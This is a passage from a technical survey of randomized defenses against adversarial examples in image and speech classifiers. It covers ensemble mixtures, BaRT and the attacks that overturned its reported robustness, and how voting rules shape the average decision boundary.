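| Optimal mixture | 70.8% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

The optimal mixture uses the convolutional network for 27.4% of queries, the perceptron for 6.1% and the recurrent network for 66.5%. These probabilities make the three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by switching between them. The mixture still misclassifies about 70% of images, while the best single network would misclassify 88.4%. Transfer limits the gain, because even networks with quite different designs shared many weaknesses.

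On ImageNet, the pool had six networks, and the attacks were universal perturbations, each a single pattern that fools a given network when added to almost any image. With a budget of ten brightness levels, the optimal mixture was 42% accurate, compared with 22% for the best single network. Two of the six, VGG-16 and VGG-19, have similar designs, and the perturbation built for VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 73.5% of images. The optimal mixture used VGG-19 for 40% of queries and never used VGG-16, since a near-copy of a model already in the pool adds almost nothing.

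The mixture lowers accuracy on ordinary images because it sends some of them to weaker networks. With the probabilities that are best when every user is an attacker, clean accuracy would be 91.7%, compared with 95.5% for the most accurate network.

The main weakness of these results is that the attacker chooses from a short list of perturbations, each targeting a single network rather than the mixture. An attacker who averaged the gradients of all the networks could probably do better, so the 42% is an upper bound, and perhaps a loose one. The MNIST attack also took only one step.

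Sengupta and colleagues then repeated the MNIST test with adversarially trained networks and added a stronger attack by Carlini and Wagner. They reported that MTDeep misclassified about 24% of attacked images, while the convolutional network alone misclassified 20%. An optimal mixture cannot do worse than its best member, since it could use that member every time. The 24% is close to what choosing each network with equal probability would give. Given the paper's fooling rates, the optimal mixture would misclassify about 16%. Neither figure is reliable, because they ran the stronger attack on only 20 images. In a later version, Sengupta, Kambhampati and Chakraborti (2019) combined MTDeep with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbations built for other networks, and reported further gains.

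*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) extends this approach from networks to whole defenses. It builds a table of the robustness of each defense in a finite set against each white-box attack in another finite set. The table defines a finite zero-sum game, which always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Linear programming finds the defender's probabilities, and the dual problem gives the attacker's. The resulting robustness guarantee covers only the attacks in the table, and adding an attack can lower the guaranteed robustness but cannot raise it unless the defender also adds a new defense.

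### Replacing the pool

Attackers have time to study a fixed pool of models. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes this problem for products with built-in cameras. A manufacturer usually installs the same model in every unit and leaves it unchanged until the next software update. An attacker can buy one unit, extract the model from its memory, and build adversarial examples that work on all the others. The paper proposes that the system generate its own new models after deployment.

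Morphence, a defense that Amich and Eshete published in 2021, replaces its pool of models with a new one after a certain number of queries. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) adds a detector for inputs that differ from the training data.

Renewal should help most against attackers who need many queries, or a long time, to find a perturbation. It also makes a stolen copy of the model less useful if perturbations transfer poorly from old models to new ones. It helps much less against a white-box attacker who knows how the system produces its models. Such an attacker can generate similar models and average gradients over them, as EOT does with resize patterns.

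### The argument that randomization matters

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued that every deterministic classifier is worse than some random mixture. They considered two classes and an attacker who can move each input by a limited distance but incurs a penalty for doing so. In one version, the penalty is λ, between 0 and 1, for each input changed. In another, it grows with the distance moved. The attacker tries to maximize the error rate minus this penalty.

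Their first theorem is that this game has no equilibrium in which both players are deterministic. Once the defender adapts to an attack, a different attack becomes optimal. Their second theorem shows how the defender can exploit this by mixing two classifiers. The first, h₁, can be any deterministic classifier, and the second, h₂, is the best classifier for data altered by the optimal attack on h₁. A mixture that uses h₁ with a high enough probability, and h₂ otherwise, has a strictly lower worst-case score than h₁ alone. This theorem assumes that the attacker does not randomize.

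Pinot and colleagues illustrate the idea with a drawing of two groups of points. An attacker can fool the original classifier on eight of them. Adversarial training moves the boundary, which prevents five of these attacks but creates four new ones, leaving seven. Suppose the defender instead flips a fair coin to choose between the original classifier and one adapted to the attack. Six of the original attacks then work half the time, two still always work, and three new ones work half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5.

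They turned the theorem into a training method called Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT). It trains the first network by ordinary adversarial training and the second on adversarial examples built to fool the first. The defense uses the second network for about one query in five. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, they reported 55% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under PGD rose from 26% to 40%.

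The evaluation seemed careful. With only two networks, Pinot and colleagues could compute the expected loss exactly, so sampling noise could not have weakened the attack.

### Why an exact average can still mislead

PGD can use the exact gradient of the expected loss and still get stuck, because the gradients of two models can cancel when opposite changes fool them. Starting from a random point can break such a tie, but PGD can also go wrong when the gradients don't cancel. Let the first model's margin (the score of the correct class minus that of its rival) be 1 − u and the second's 1 − v, where u and v are changes to two different pixels, and let the ℓ2 budget be 1.1. The attacker can spend the whole budget on one pixel or split it:

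| Perturbation (u, v) | Margins of the two models | Average loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0) | −0.1 and 1 | 0.53 | 50% |
| (0.78, 0.78) | 0.22 and 0.22 | 0.59 | 0% |

The loss is the cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−margin)). Splitting the budget between the two models gives the highest average loss, so PGD moves towards that split even though it fools neither model. More steps, more restarts and more accurate gradients only bring the attack closer to the same split.

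Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear models with two classes, each PGD step on the expected loss is the same as a PGD step against a single auxiliary classifier whose weights are a weighted average of the models' weights. The defense may never use such a classifier. PGD on the expected loss can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists and every model initially classifies the input correctly, so they call the attack inconsistent.

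An earlier paper, *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019), also avoided the average loss, but by defining the optimal attack as the noise that minimizes the accuracy of the most accurate classifier in the set. It showed how to find such noise exactly for linear classifiers.

### How ARC works

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), deals with the models one at a time and checks the error rate directly. For linear models with two classes, it works as follows:

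1. Sort the models by how often the defense uses them, and start with no perturbation.
2. For the next model i, find the distance ζ from the input to its decision boundary and the most efficient direction g for crossing it.
3. Combine this direction with the current perturbation δ to form a candidate:

$$\hat{\delta} = \gamma\,(\delta + \beta g)$$

4. Set β large enough that the candidate fools model i whenever ζ is smaller than the budget, and set γ so that the candidate uses the whole budget.
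5. Compute the expected accuracy of the defense on the candidate. Keep the candidate if accuracy does not go up, and otherwise return to the previous perturbation.
6. Repeat from step 2 until every model has had a turn.

In the two-pixel example, ARC starts with the perturbation (1.1, 0), which fools the first model. For the second model, it tries approximately (0.11, 1.09), which fools only that model. Either perturbation lowers accuracy to 50%, whereas PGD leaves it at 100%.

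ARC is consistent for linear models, but it does not always find the best perturbation. If the budget in the example is 1.5, the perturbation (1.06, 1.06) fools both models, and PGD would find it. A single pass of ARC goes from (1.5, 0) to about (0.66, 1.35) and still fools only one model. An evaluator should therefore run both attacks and keep the better result for each image. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (Gnecco-Heredia, 2023) defines two properties that an attack on a mixture should have, effectiveness and maximality, and reports that no existing attack had both. It proposes the lattice climber attack, which has guarantees for linear models with two classes.

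Neural networks have curved boundaries, so ARC approximates each network by a linear function near the current input and finds the closest boundary of that approximation. Because the approximation is reliable only near that input, ARC takes a small step, projects the result back into the budget, and repeats. With many classes, checking the boundary to every rival class is slow. Checking only four rival classes made the attack more than 14 times faster on CIFAR-100 without making it weaker.

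### The ensembles under ARC

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained their own BAT ensembles and attacked them with both methods, using a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The single network in the table is also the first member of the ensemble.

| Network | Single network, PGD | BAT ensemble, PGD on the expected loss | BAT ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
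| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The ensemble looked much more robust than the single network under PGD but was less robust under ARC. This held for every architecture, dataset and norm in the main comparisons. Ten random restarts did not help PGD against the ResNet-20 ensemble, where accuracy was 63.0% with restarts and 61.1% without, as one would expect if the attack was maximizing the wrong quantity.

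The second network is probably easy to fool, because it never trains on perturbations aimed at itself. The ensembles used it for about one query in ten, so even where the first network resists attack, the attacker can cause an error about 10% of the time. That would lower 45.7% to about 41%, which roughly explains the size of the drop. The gain that BAT was supposed to provide would have to come from images on which the attacker can fool the first network but not both. There was little sign of this gain under ARC. Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and found that the ensemble was always most robust to ARC when it used only the first network.

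They also tested three networks trained with DVERGE, a method that gives the members of an ensemble different weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on perturbations built for the others and failed completely on those built for itself. In the favorable case of the game, where no perturbation fools more than one of the three, choosing among them with equal probability would give about 67% accuracy. PGD on the expected loss reduced accuracy to 43.4%, and ARC reduced it to 14.9%, which means that ARC's perturbations fooled more than two of the three networks on average. Measuring transfer between pairs of networks had not revealed these shared weaknesses.

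These experiments show that particular ensembles are weak. Another set of networks might still have a large enough share of images that no single perturbation can exploit.

### When a deterministic classifier does as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that with two classes, for any randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. They measured robustness by the average error rate under the worst perturbation within the attacker's budget, with no penalty for perturbing an input.

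Let p(x) be the probability that the randomized classifier puts input x in class 1. For any threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that assigns x to class 1 when p(x) is greater than t. Suppose the attacker can reduce p(x) to 0.7 on an image from class 1. The randomized classifier is then wrong 30% of the time, and the deterministic classifier is wrong if t is 0.7 or more, which is true of 30% of all thresholds. The same reasoning works for class 0. The randomized classifier's error rate is therefore the average of the deterministic classifiers' error rates over all thresholds, so at least one of them has an error rate no higher than the randomized classifier's.

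This is compatible with the two-model game, where a fair coin beat both A and B. The deterministic competitor combines the two models. With a threshold below 1/2, it answers "class 1" if at least one model does. With a higher threshold, it does so only if both do. Suppose the attacker can always fool either model but never both at once. The first rule is then always right on class 1 and always wrong on class 0. If 60% of the images belong to class 1, its error rate is 40%, compared with 50% for the coin.

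Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, in problems with two classes, for every randomized ensemble, some deterministic weighted vote over the same models is at least as robust. Similarly, for every classifier that adds random noise to its input, there is an equally good deterministic classifier of a form that slightly generalizes randomized smoothing. They also show that mixing cannot help if the pool already contains every "at least one" and "both" combination of its members. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general way to remove the randomness from noise-based classifiers.

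The deterministic classifier may take more computation to run, because a weighted vote needs the output of every model, while random choice needs only one. A defender with limited computing power may therefore prefer to randomize even when a better deterministic classifier exists.

Pinot and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because their theorem penalizes the attacker for each perturbation. Against a randomized classifier, the attacker incurs the full penalty for a perturbation that works only some of the time. If the penalty λ is 0.2 and a perturbation would succeed with probability 0.1, it isn't worth using. Against a deterministic classifier, a perturbation either works every time or not at all, so the attacker incurs the penalty only for perturbations that work. The advantage of randomizing thus depends on this penalty, which standard robustness tests don't include.

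With three or more classes, randomizing can help even when perturbations carry no penalty. Take three equally likely inputs, each from a different class, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side length 1, and let the ℓ2 budget be 0.55. The attacker can move any two inputs to a common point, but not all three. A deterministic classifier gives each common point one label, so it can protect only one of the three inputs, and its error rate under attack is 2/3. A randomized classifier can flip a fair coin between the two possible labels at every point that two inputs can reach, so it is wrong at most half the time on each input.

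Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, studied such cases for data distributions made of separate points. They identified three structural conditions the data must meet for randomizing to help, and constructed several artificial distributions on which it significantly lowers the best achievable error rate. For randomizing to help on real images, the attacker would have to be able to confuse images from several classes in a similar pattern, and the defender would have to find a classifier that exploits this pattern.

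## Barrage of Random Transforms

Random resizing uses only one kind of image change, and an attacker needs few random draws to estimate its average gradient. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) combines many kinds of image change. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) accepted that attackers could defeat each change alone, but proposed that a long random sequence of these weak defenses would be a strong defense.

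### How BaRT transforms an image

BaRT has 25 transformations in ten groups. Five groups contain one transformation each: reduced color precision, JPEG compression, a swirl around a random point, random noise, and random changes to the image's frequency components. The other five contain, respectively, two ways of zooming, four shifts in color, three contrast adjustments, four conversions to grayscale, and seven kinds of blurring or noise removal.

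For each image, BaRT picks k of the ten groups at random, takes one transformation from each, and applies them in random order. Each transformation also has random settings. For example, JPEG quality varies from 55 to 95, and the random zoom cuts 10 to 50 pixels from each edge of a 224-pixel image before stretching the rest to full size. The designers adjusted these ranges on ten training images until they could reliably recognize the results.

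With k = 10, BaRT uses every group, and the number of possible sequences is

$$10! \times (2 \times 4 \times 3 \times 4 \times 7) \approx 2.4 \text{ billion}$$

even without counting the settings. Random resizing has 12,528 patterns. As the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, BaRT applies the transformations during training as well as inference, so that the network learns to cope with them.

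BaRT is meant to force an attacker to find one perturbation that works under all these combinations. A change that helps the attack under one sequence may do nothing under another, and the designers hoped that few perturbations would work under most sequences. As with random resizing, having many possible sequences does not by itself make the attack hard. But BaRT's transformations also vary much more than small shifts in size and position, so its gradients could be much noisier.

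### The 24-fold gain

NVIDIA's blog post on the same research, *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, gives the main results on ImageNet. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among its first five choices.

| Network | Clean top-1 | Clean top-5 | Attacked top-1 | Attacked top-5 |
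|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 with adversarial training | 78% | 94% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, no defense | 76% | 93% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 5 | 65% | 85% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50 with BaRT, k = 10 | 65% | 85% | 36% | 57% |

The advertised 24-fold improvement is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%, and it is so large mainly because the comparison network was almost completely broken. On top-5 accuracy, the improvement is about tenfold. The comparison network, trained to withstand FGSM, did better than BaRT when Raff and colleagues attacked both with FGSM.

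The designers adapted their attack to the defense. They used PGD with up to 40 steps and 40 draws per step, or up to 1,600 gradients per image. Some of the transformations are not differentiable, so they also used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation and computing gradients through the imitation. Each network took as input the image, the coordinates of each pixel and the transformation's random settings.

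Running all the attacks took almost a year of computing time on NVIDIA's DGX servers. NVIDIA presents this as an advantage of the defense and compares it to cryptography, where an attack only has to require too much computation to be practical. But a more efficient attack than the ones tested might need much less.

### Noise or robustness?

Raff and colleagues also checked whether their attack was failing for technical reasons. The gradients neither vanished nor exploded. With k = 5 and ten draws per step, increasing the number of PGD steps from 40 to 520 lowered top-1 accuracy only from 19.4% to 18.3%.

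They then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients at successive PGD steps, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Its absolute value averaged 0.28 with no transformations and 0.016 with ten. They concluded that PGD was failing because no single perturbation could work under so many different transformations.

Noisy gradients would produce the same pattern. Suppose the gradient estimates at two successive steps have the same true gradient g but independent errors, each with an expected squared length of V. Their cosine similarity is then approximately

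$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + V}$$

A value of 0.016 means that V is about 60 times ‖g‖², even after averaging 40 draws. The true gradient also changes between steps, as the undefended network's value of 0.28 shows. If it changes as much under BaRT, V is still about 17 times ‖g‖². The measurement therefore does not rule out that an attack could succeed if it handled the noise better.

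This remains possible even though extra steps did not help. More steps cannot correct a systematic error in the gradient, and the imitation networks turned out to cause a large one.

### Why the imitation networks failed

BaRT's designers helped with the details but could not release the code or the trained weights, so Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt it. Their version left out a few transformations, including seam carving, which removes irregular paths of pixels and was under patent.

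The tests of the rebuilt defense used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten transformations per image. Every attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attacks differed only in how they computed gradients through the transformations. The table gives accuracy for the rebuilt defense and for a version with only differentiable transformations.

| Gradient used by the attack | Rebuilt BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
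|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where available, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.1% |

The original method made the defense look about twice as robust as it was under exact gradients. Even the identity function, which treats every transformation as if it left the image unchanged, worked better than the imitation networks.

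Part of the problem was the networks' design. Each had five convolutional layers with 5 × 5 filters, which combine pixels up to two positions away, and one with 3 × 3 filters, which combine pixels up to one position away. An output pixel could therefore depend only on input pixels within 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 positions. BaRT's random zoom can cut 50 pixels from every edge, which moves a point 50 pixels down and 50 pixels across to the top left corner, and the network can't reproduce a shift that large.

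Sitawarin and colleagues suggest three other causes. Training may not have found the best imitation. The networks also learned from untransformed images, but during the attack they received images already altered by other transformations. Finally, a gradient passes backward through all ten transformations, so one bad approximation can ruin the result, and small errors accumulate. As a rough illustration, if each transformation preserved 90% of the useful signal, ten would preserve about 35%.

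An accurate imitation could also have failed, because functions with similar values can have very different gradients. NVIDIA justifies the method by arguing that the gradients should be similar too, but the functions x and x + 0.01 sin(100x) are a counterexample. They never differ by more than 0.01, yet the slope of the first is always 1 while the slope of the second varies between 0 and 2. The rebuilt networks had a mean squared error below 0.01 on each pixel, but an error close to that limit would amount to about 25 brightness levels, which is more than the attacker's perturbation budget.

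The 25.2% is not directly comparable with the original 36%, because Imagenette has only ten classes, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. It is also an upper bound, since the attack still used imitation networks for the non-differentiable transformations. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that designers use only differentiable transformations, so that poor imitations cannot cause an attack to fail.

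### Building a stronger version to attack

BaRT might have failed because its designers chose the transformations and settings by eye. To test this, Sitawarin and colleagues built a stronger defense of the same type. They started with 33 kinds of transformation and replaced non-differentiable operations with smooth versions. For example, they replaced rounding a number x to the nearest integer [x] with

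$$[x] + (x - [x])^3$$

The defense itself used the smooth version, so the attacker could compute exact gradients and did not need BPDA.

Bayesian optimization tuned the settings, using the results of earlier trials to choose which to test next. Each trial trained a network and attacked it, and one search took about two days. The final Imagenette defense chose 14 of 18 kinds of transformation for each draw and averaged the class probabilities over 20 draws. Its clean accuracy was 89.0%.

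### Averaging before computing the loss

The standard EOT attack was a poor match for this defense because it averaged losses, while the defense averaged probabilities. Let z(x; r) be the network's raw outputs, or logits, under draw r, and let σ be the softmax function. Sitawarin and colleagues compared these objectives for a perturbation δ:

$$H_{\text{EOT}}(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_r\left[L\left(z(x+\delta;r),y\right)\right]$$

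$$H_{\text{softmax}}(\delta) = L\left(\mathbb{E}_r\left[\sigma(z(x+\delta;r))\right],y\right)$$

$$H_{\text{logits}}(\delta) = L\left(\mathbb{E}_r\left[z(x+\delta;r)\right],y\right)$$

The softmax objective matches the defense's own decision rule. The logits objective doesn't, but it worked better in the attack. It avoids the softmax, whose gradient becomes very small when the network is confident. They combined it with the linear loss

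$$L_{\text{linear}} = \max_{j\ne y}\bar{z}_j - \bar{z}_y$$

where z̄ is the average of the logits. This is the lead of the strongest wrong class over the correct one.

The linear loss also makes better use of a small number of draws, because it gives each draw the same weight for a given rival class. EOT with cross-entropy gives most weight to draws the model already misclassifies. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one has a probability of 0.99 on nine draws and 0.01 on the tenth. The tenth draw then receives 92% of the total weight, so averaging all ten removes little more noise than using a single draw.

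Sitawarin and colleagues found that the variance of the gradient signs across draws was highest under EOT, the weakest of these attacks, and lowest with the linear loss. In a 200-step attack, increasing the draws per step from 5 to 20 reduced accuracy from 70.7% to 62.5% with the linear loss, while accuracy under EOT stayed at about 75%.

### Using one order of transformations per step

The new attacks also chose one sequence of transformations per step and varied only its random settings between draws, whereas baseline EOT chose a new sequence for every draw. Using one sequence per step let the computer process the draws together, and this change alone reduced accuracy under EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%.

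The variance of the gradient signs fell from 0.97 to 0.94. If a pixel's sign were positive on half the draws and negative on the other half, its variance would be 1. At 0.97, a typical pixel has the same sign on about 59% of draws, and at 0.94 on about 62%, so the individual gradients were only slightly better than coin flips.

Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the stronger attack to this lower variance, but their measurement covers only differences between draws within a step. Let A be the average variance among draws that share a sequence, and B the variance between the average gradients of different sequences. With n draws per step, the variance of the estimate is

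$$\frac{A+B}{n}\ \text{with independent sequences},\qquad \frac{A}{n}+B\ \text{with one shared sequence}$$

Sharing a sequence of transforms makes each step's estimate of the gradient over the whole defense noisier. The attack can still average over sequences across many steps, but lower variance does not explain why the attack improved.

This result also makes it harder to tell how much the new objectives contributed, because most of the paper's comparisons with baseline EOT changed both the objective and the sampling.

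### Skip connections and momentum

A randomized defense resembles a huge collection of models, one for each random draw of transforms, so a perturbation built on some draws must also work on others. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore tried four techniques from transfer attacks. Only the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) strengthened the attack in every setting they tested.

SGM takes advantage of the structure of residual networks, or ResNets. A block in such a network computes h + F(h), where h is its input and F is a small group of layers. The connection that carries h forward unchanged is the skip connection. In the one-dimensional case, the block multiplies the gradient by 1 + F′(h) on the backward pass. SGM changes this to

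$$1 + 0.5\,F'(h)$$

which gives the skip connection relatively more influence. An earlier explanation of SGM is that gradients through skip connections preserve simple image features that different models share. The forward pass is unchanged, so the attack still sees the defense's real outputs.

The largest improvement came from momentum, which combines the current gradient with those from earlier steps. If g is the current gradient's sign, the attacker updates a running total v by

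$$v \leftarrow \mu v + g$$

and moves the image in the direction of v. The constant μ determines how quickly old gradients lose influence. With μ = 0.9, the total is roughly a sum over the last ten steps, and with μ = 0.99, over the last hundred. Directions that recur build up, while random errors tend to cancel, as they do over many small PGD steps.

The best value of μ varied with the dataset and the transformations. The final attack therefore used aggregated momentum (AggMo), which keeps several totals with different constants and moves by their average:

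$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{x_0+\mathcal{S}}\left(x + \frac{\alpha}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}v_b\right)$$

Here x₀ is the original image, α is the step size, and B is the number of totals. Sitawarin and colleagues used B = 6, but any value of 4 or more gave about the same result.

### Results of the stronger attack

| Attack | Imagenette, budget 16/255 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
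| Baseline EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Linear loss, SGM and AggMo | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the defense seemed largely robust when tested with EOT, but the new attack reduced its accuracy to below 10%, the level of random guessing. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks designed for deterministic models, did worse than EOT on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the new attack was only slightly stronger than the baseline, so the robustness of random-transformation defenses is not always overestimated by as much as it was on Imagenette.

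Sitawarin and colleagues also removed parts of the attack. With AggMo but without the new loss, accuracy fell much more slowly, to 23%. With the linear loss and SGM but no momentum, it fell to 51%, so momentum mattered most. EOT also reduced accuracy to 51% when it shared one sequence per step, so the 51% may be due more to the sampling than to the loss or SGM. The drop from 23% to 6.3% is better evidence that the loss helped.

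Sitawarin and colleagues also trained defenses that each used only one of BaRT's groups of transformations, and attacked them with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Noise alone kept 8.4% accuracy, compression 3.6% and geometric changes 0.8%. Accuracy fell to zero for blurring, color changes, edge detection and stylization. A similar 200-step attack left the combined defense with 59.6% accuracy, but the full attack, which needed more than 1,000 steps to level off, reduced it to 6.3%.

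Combining transformations thus made the attack much slower without making the defense robust. The designers had expected individually weak defenses to become strong together, but in this test the combination was no stronger than noise alone under a shorter attack. Their own evaluation, with 40 or even 520 steps, may have stopped well before the attack had most of its effect.

### Adding adversarial training

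Sitawarin and colleagues also used the new attack to generate training examples for their defense. They compared the trained defense with deterministic networks that used standard adversarial training or TRADES, a variant that balances accuracy on clean inputs against robustness.

| Defense | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
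| TRADES | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |
| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the random defense's robustness by 11.4 points, but the combined defense was still less robust than either deterministic network and had slightly lower clean accuracy. On Imagenette, the gain was only 2.4 points.

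The poor Imagenette result is probably due to training against too weak an attack. The attack had 50 steps, already five times the usual number, but the defense's noise means that an attack needs many more to be strong. With 50 steps, similar attacks had left the original defense at about 80% accuracy, so the network trained mostly on images that it already classified correctly. Training with 1,000 steps might help, but testing this would have taken too much computation.

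### MIME and the original transformations

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* cites the CIFAR-10 result of about 29% as evidence that BaRT remained robust against a customized attack. That result was measured on a tuned, differentiable version of the defense. The paper then evaluates attacks on BaRT with the original mix of transformations, including the non-differentiable ones.

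The attack, Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME), combines EOT with a single momentum term:

$$g^{(i)} = \gamma g^{(i-1)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\partial L}{\partial t_j(x^{(i)})}$$

Here tⱼ is a random sequence of transformations, N is the number of draws, and γ sets how quickly old gradients lose influence. The derivative is with respect to the transformed image, not the original. Read literally, the formula applies that gradient to the original image as if the transformations were the identity function. This would explain how MIME handles non-differentiable transformations.

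On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, MIME was stronger than the two attacks it was compared with, neither of which averaged over draws. MIME reduced accuracy from 98.4% to 3.4% with one transformation per image, from 95.3% to 15.0% with five, and from 92.5% to 43.5% with ten.

The 43.5% is weak evidence that ten transformations make BaRT robust. MIME used ten steps of 0.0031, so a pixel could reach the edge of the budget only if every step moved it in the same direction. With γ = 0.5, momentum averaged over only about two steps. The attack used 100 gradients per image, while the attack on the Imagenette defense used more than 10,000.

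The paper's transfer tests also suggest that the attack was too weak. Perturbations built for BaRT with five transformations left the ten-transformation version with 44.4% accuracy, and perturbations built for that version left it with almost the same. The two accuracies were measured on slightly different selections of images, but an attack built for the defense it is tested on should do clearly better than one built for a simpler defense.

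The paper also includes BaRT in a random mixture of defenses. The best mixture kept about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack in the study, compared with 45% for the best single defense. It used BaRT with one and five transformations but not ten, because attacking the ten-transformation version took too much computation. The attacks on the mixture targeted at most two defenses at a time, so an attack on all of them at once could reduce accuracy below about 63%.

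### Attackers without access to the model

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested BaRT against attackers who don't know its weights. Such an attacker has some of the training images, asks the defense to label them, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then builds perturbations that fool the substitute and hopes they also fool BaRT. BaRT's noisy gradients do not directly hinder this attack, because it never computes them.

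On CIFAR-10, BaRT with one, four or seven transformations did about as well as an undefended network, and BaRT with ten usually did worse. But against an attacker who had the whole training set, every version was at least 12 percentage points more accurate than the undefended network. The ten-transformation version was only about 48% accurate on images the attacker had not changed, more than 40 points below the undefended network.

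BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. Every version improved accuracy against attackers with at least a quarter of the training data, and some gained more than 25 points against an attacker with all of it. But eight transformations gave no more protection than four or six, and lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points.

Mahmood and colleagues concluded that designers must choose the transformations separately for each dataset. The choice of network and training matters too. With ten transformations on CIFAR-10, the version of BaRT they tested had a clean accuracy of 48%, while the version attacked with MIME, which was built on a large pretrained network, reached 92.5%. BaRT defenses can therefore behave very differently, and the robustness of one is weak evidence of the robustness of another.

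## Randomized smoothing and the average decision boundary

Let p(x) be the probability, over draws, that a randomized classifier gives input x the correct label y:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{r}\left[f(x;r) = y\right]$$

For a deterministic classifier, p(x) is always 0 or 1.

With two classes and a majority vote, the average decision boundary is the set of inputs where p(x) = 1/2. Near this boundary, the draws disagree, and a defense that uses few of them changes its answer from query to query. If p(x) is close to 1, nearly all draws agree, so a single draw is reliable. The table gives the chance that the vote is correct.

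| p(x) | 1 vote | 11 votes | 101 votes | 10,001 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% | 98% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 75% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 99.97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Near the boundary, the defense needs about 1/(p(x) − 1/2)² votes to be right 98% of the time. With more than two classes, the correct class only has to be the most common one, so p(x) = 0.4 is enough if two other classes get 0.3 each.

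If the defense's answer changes when the same image is submitted again, the image is therefore near the boundary, and taking more votes narrows the region where this happens. As the number of votes grows, the defense approaches a deterministic classifier with an ordinary boundary, and an attacker can search for inputs on the wrong side of it. If p(x), the chance that a single vote is correct, is 0.3 on an attacked image, a two-class defense with many votes will almost always misclassify it.

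Any remaining robustness must come from where the average decision boundary lies. Lucas and colleagues found evidence of this by using PGD to attack two classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an image. One drew new noise for every query, and the other always reused the same noise. Their accuracy under attack was about the same once each voted over roughly five copies.

### Different rules, different boundaries

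In the earlier two-class example, the correct class scored 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 on three draws. That image is on the correct side of the majority-vote boundary but the wrong side of the mean-score boundary.

The two boundaries can be far apart. Suppose the scores on the original image are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25, and each unit of perturbation lowers all three by 0.2. The mean score falls below 1/2 after 0.42 units, while the vote changes only after 1.25 units, when the first two draws switch together. An attacker limited to one unit can therefore fool the mean-score rule but not the vote. With scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, the mean is correct and the vote is wrong, so neither rule is always safer.

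Averaging the network's raw outputs gives another boundary. Raw outputs have no upper limit, and Olivier and Raj warn that a few draws on which the attack produces very large outputs could dominate the average. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 on nine draws and trails by 20 on the tenth. The average lead is −1.1, so the answer is wrong. Averaging softmax scores instead limits the influence of the tenth draw, and the correct class wins with a mean score of about 0.66.

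A vote can also be useless if there are too many possible answers. Olivier and Raj found that a speech recognizer typically produced 100 different transcriptions from 100 noisy copies of a recording. At their higher noise level, one recognizer's word error rate was 63% with a single copy and 69% with a vote over 100 whole transcriptions. Voting on each word separately, over 16 copies, reduced the error rate to 50%.

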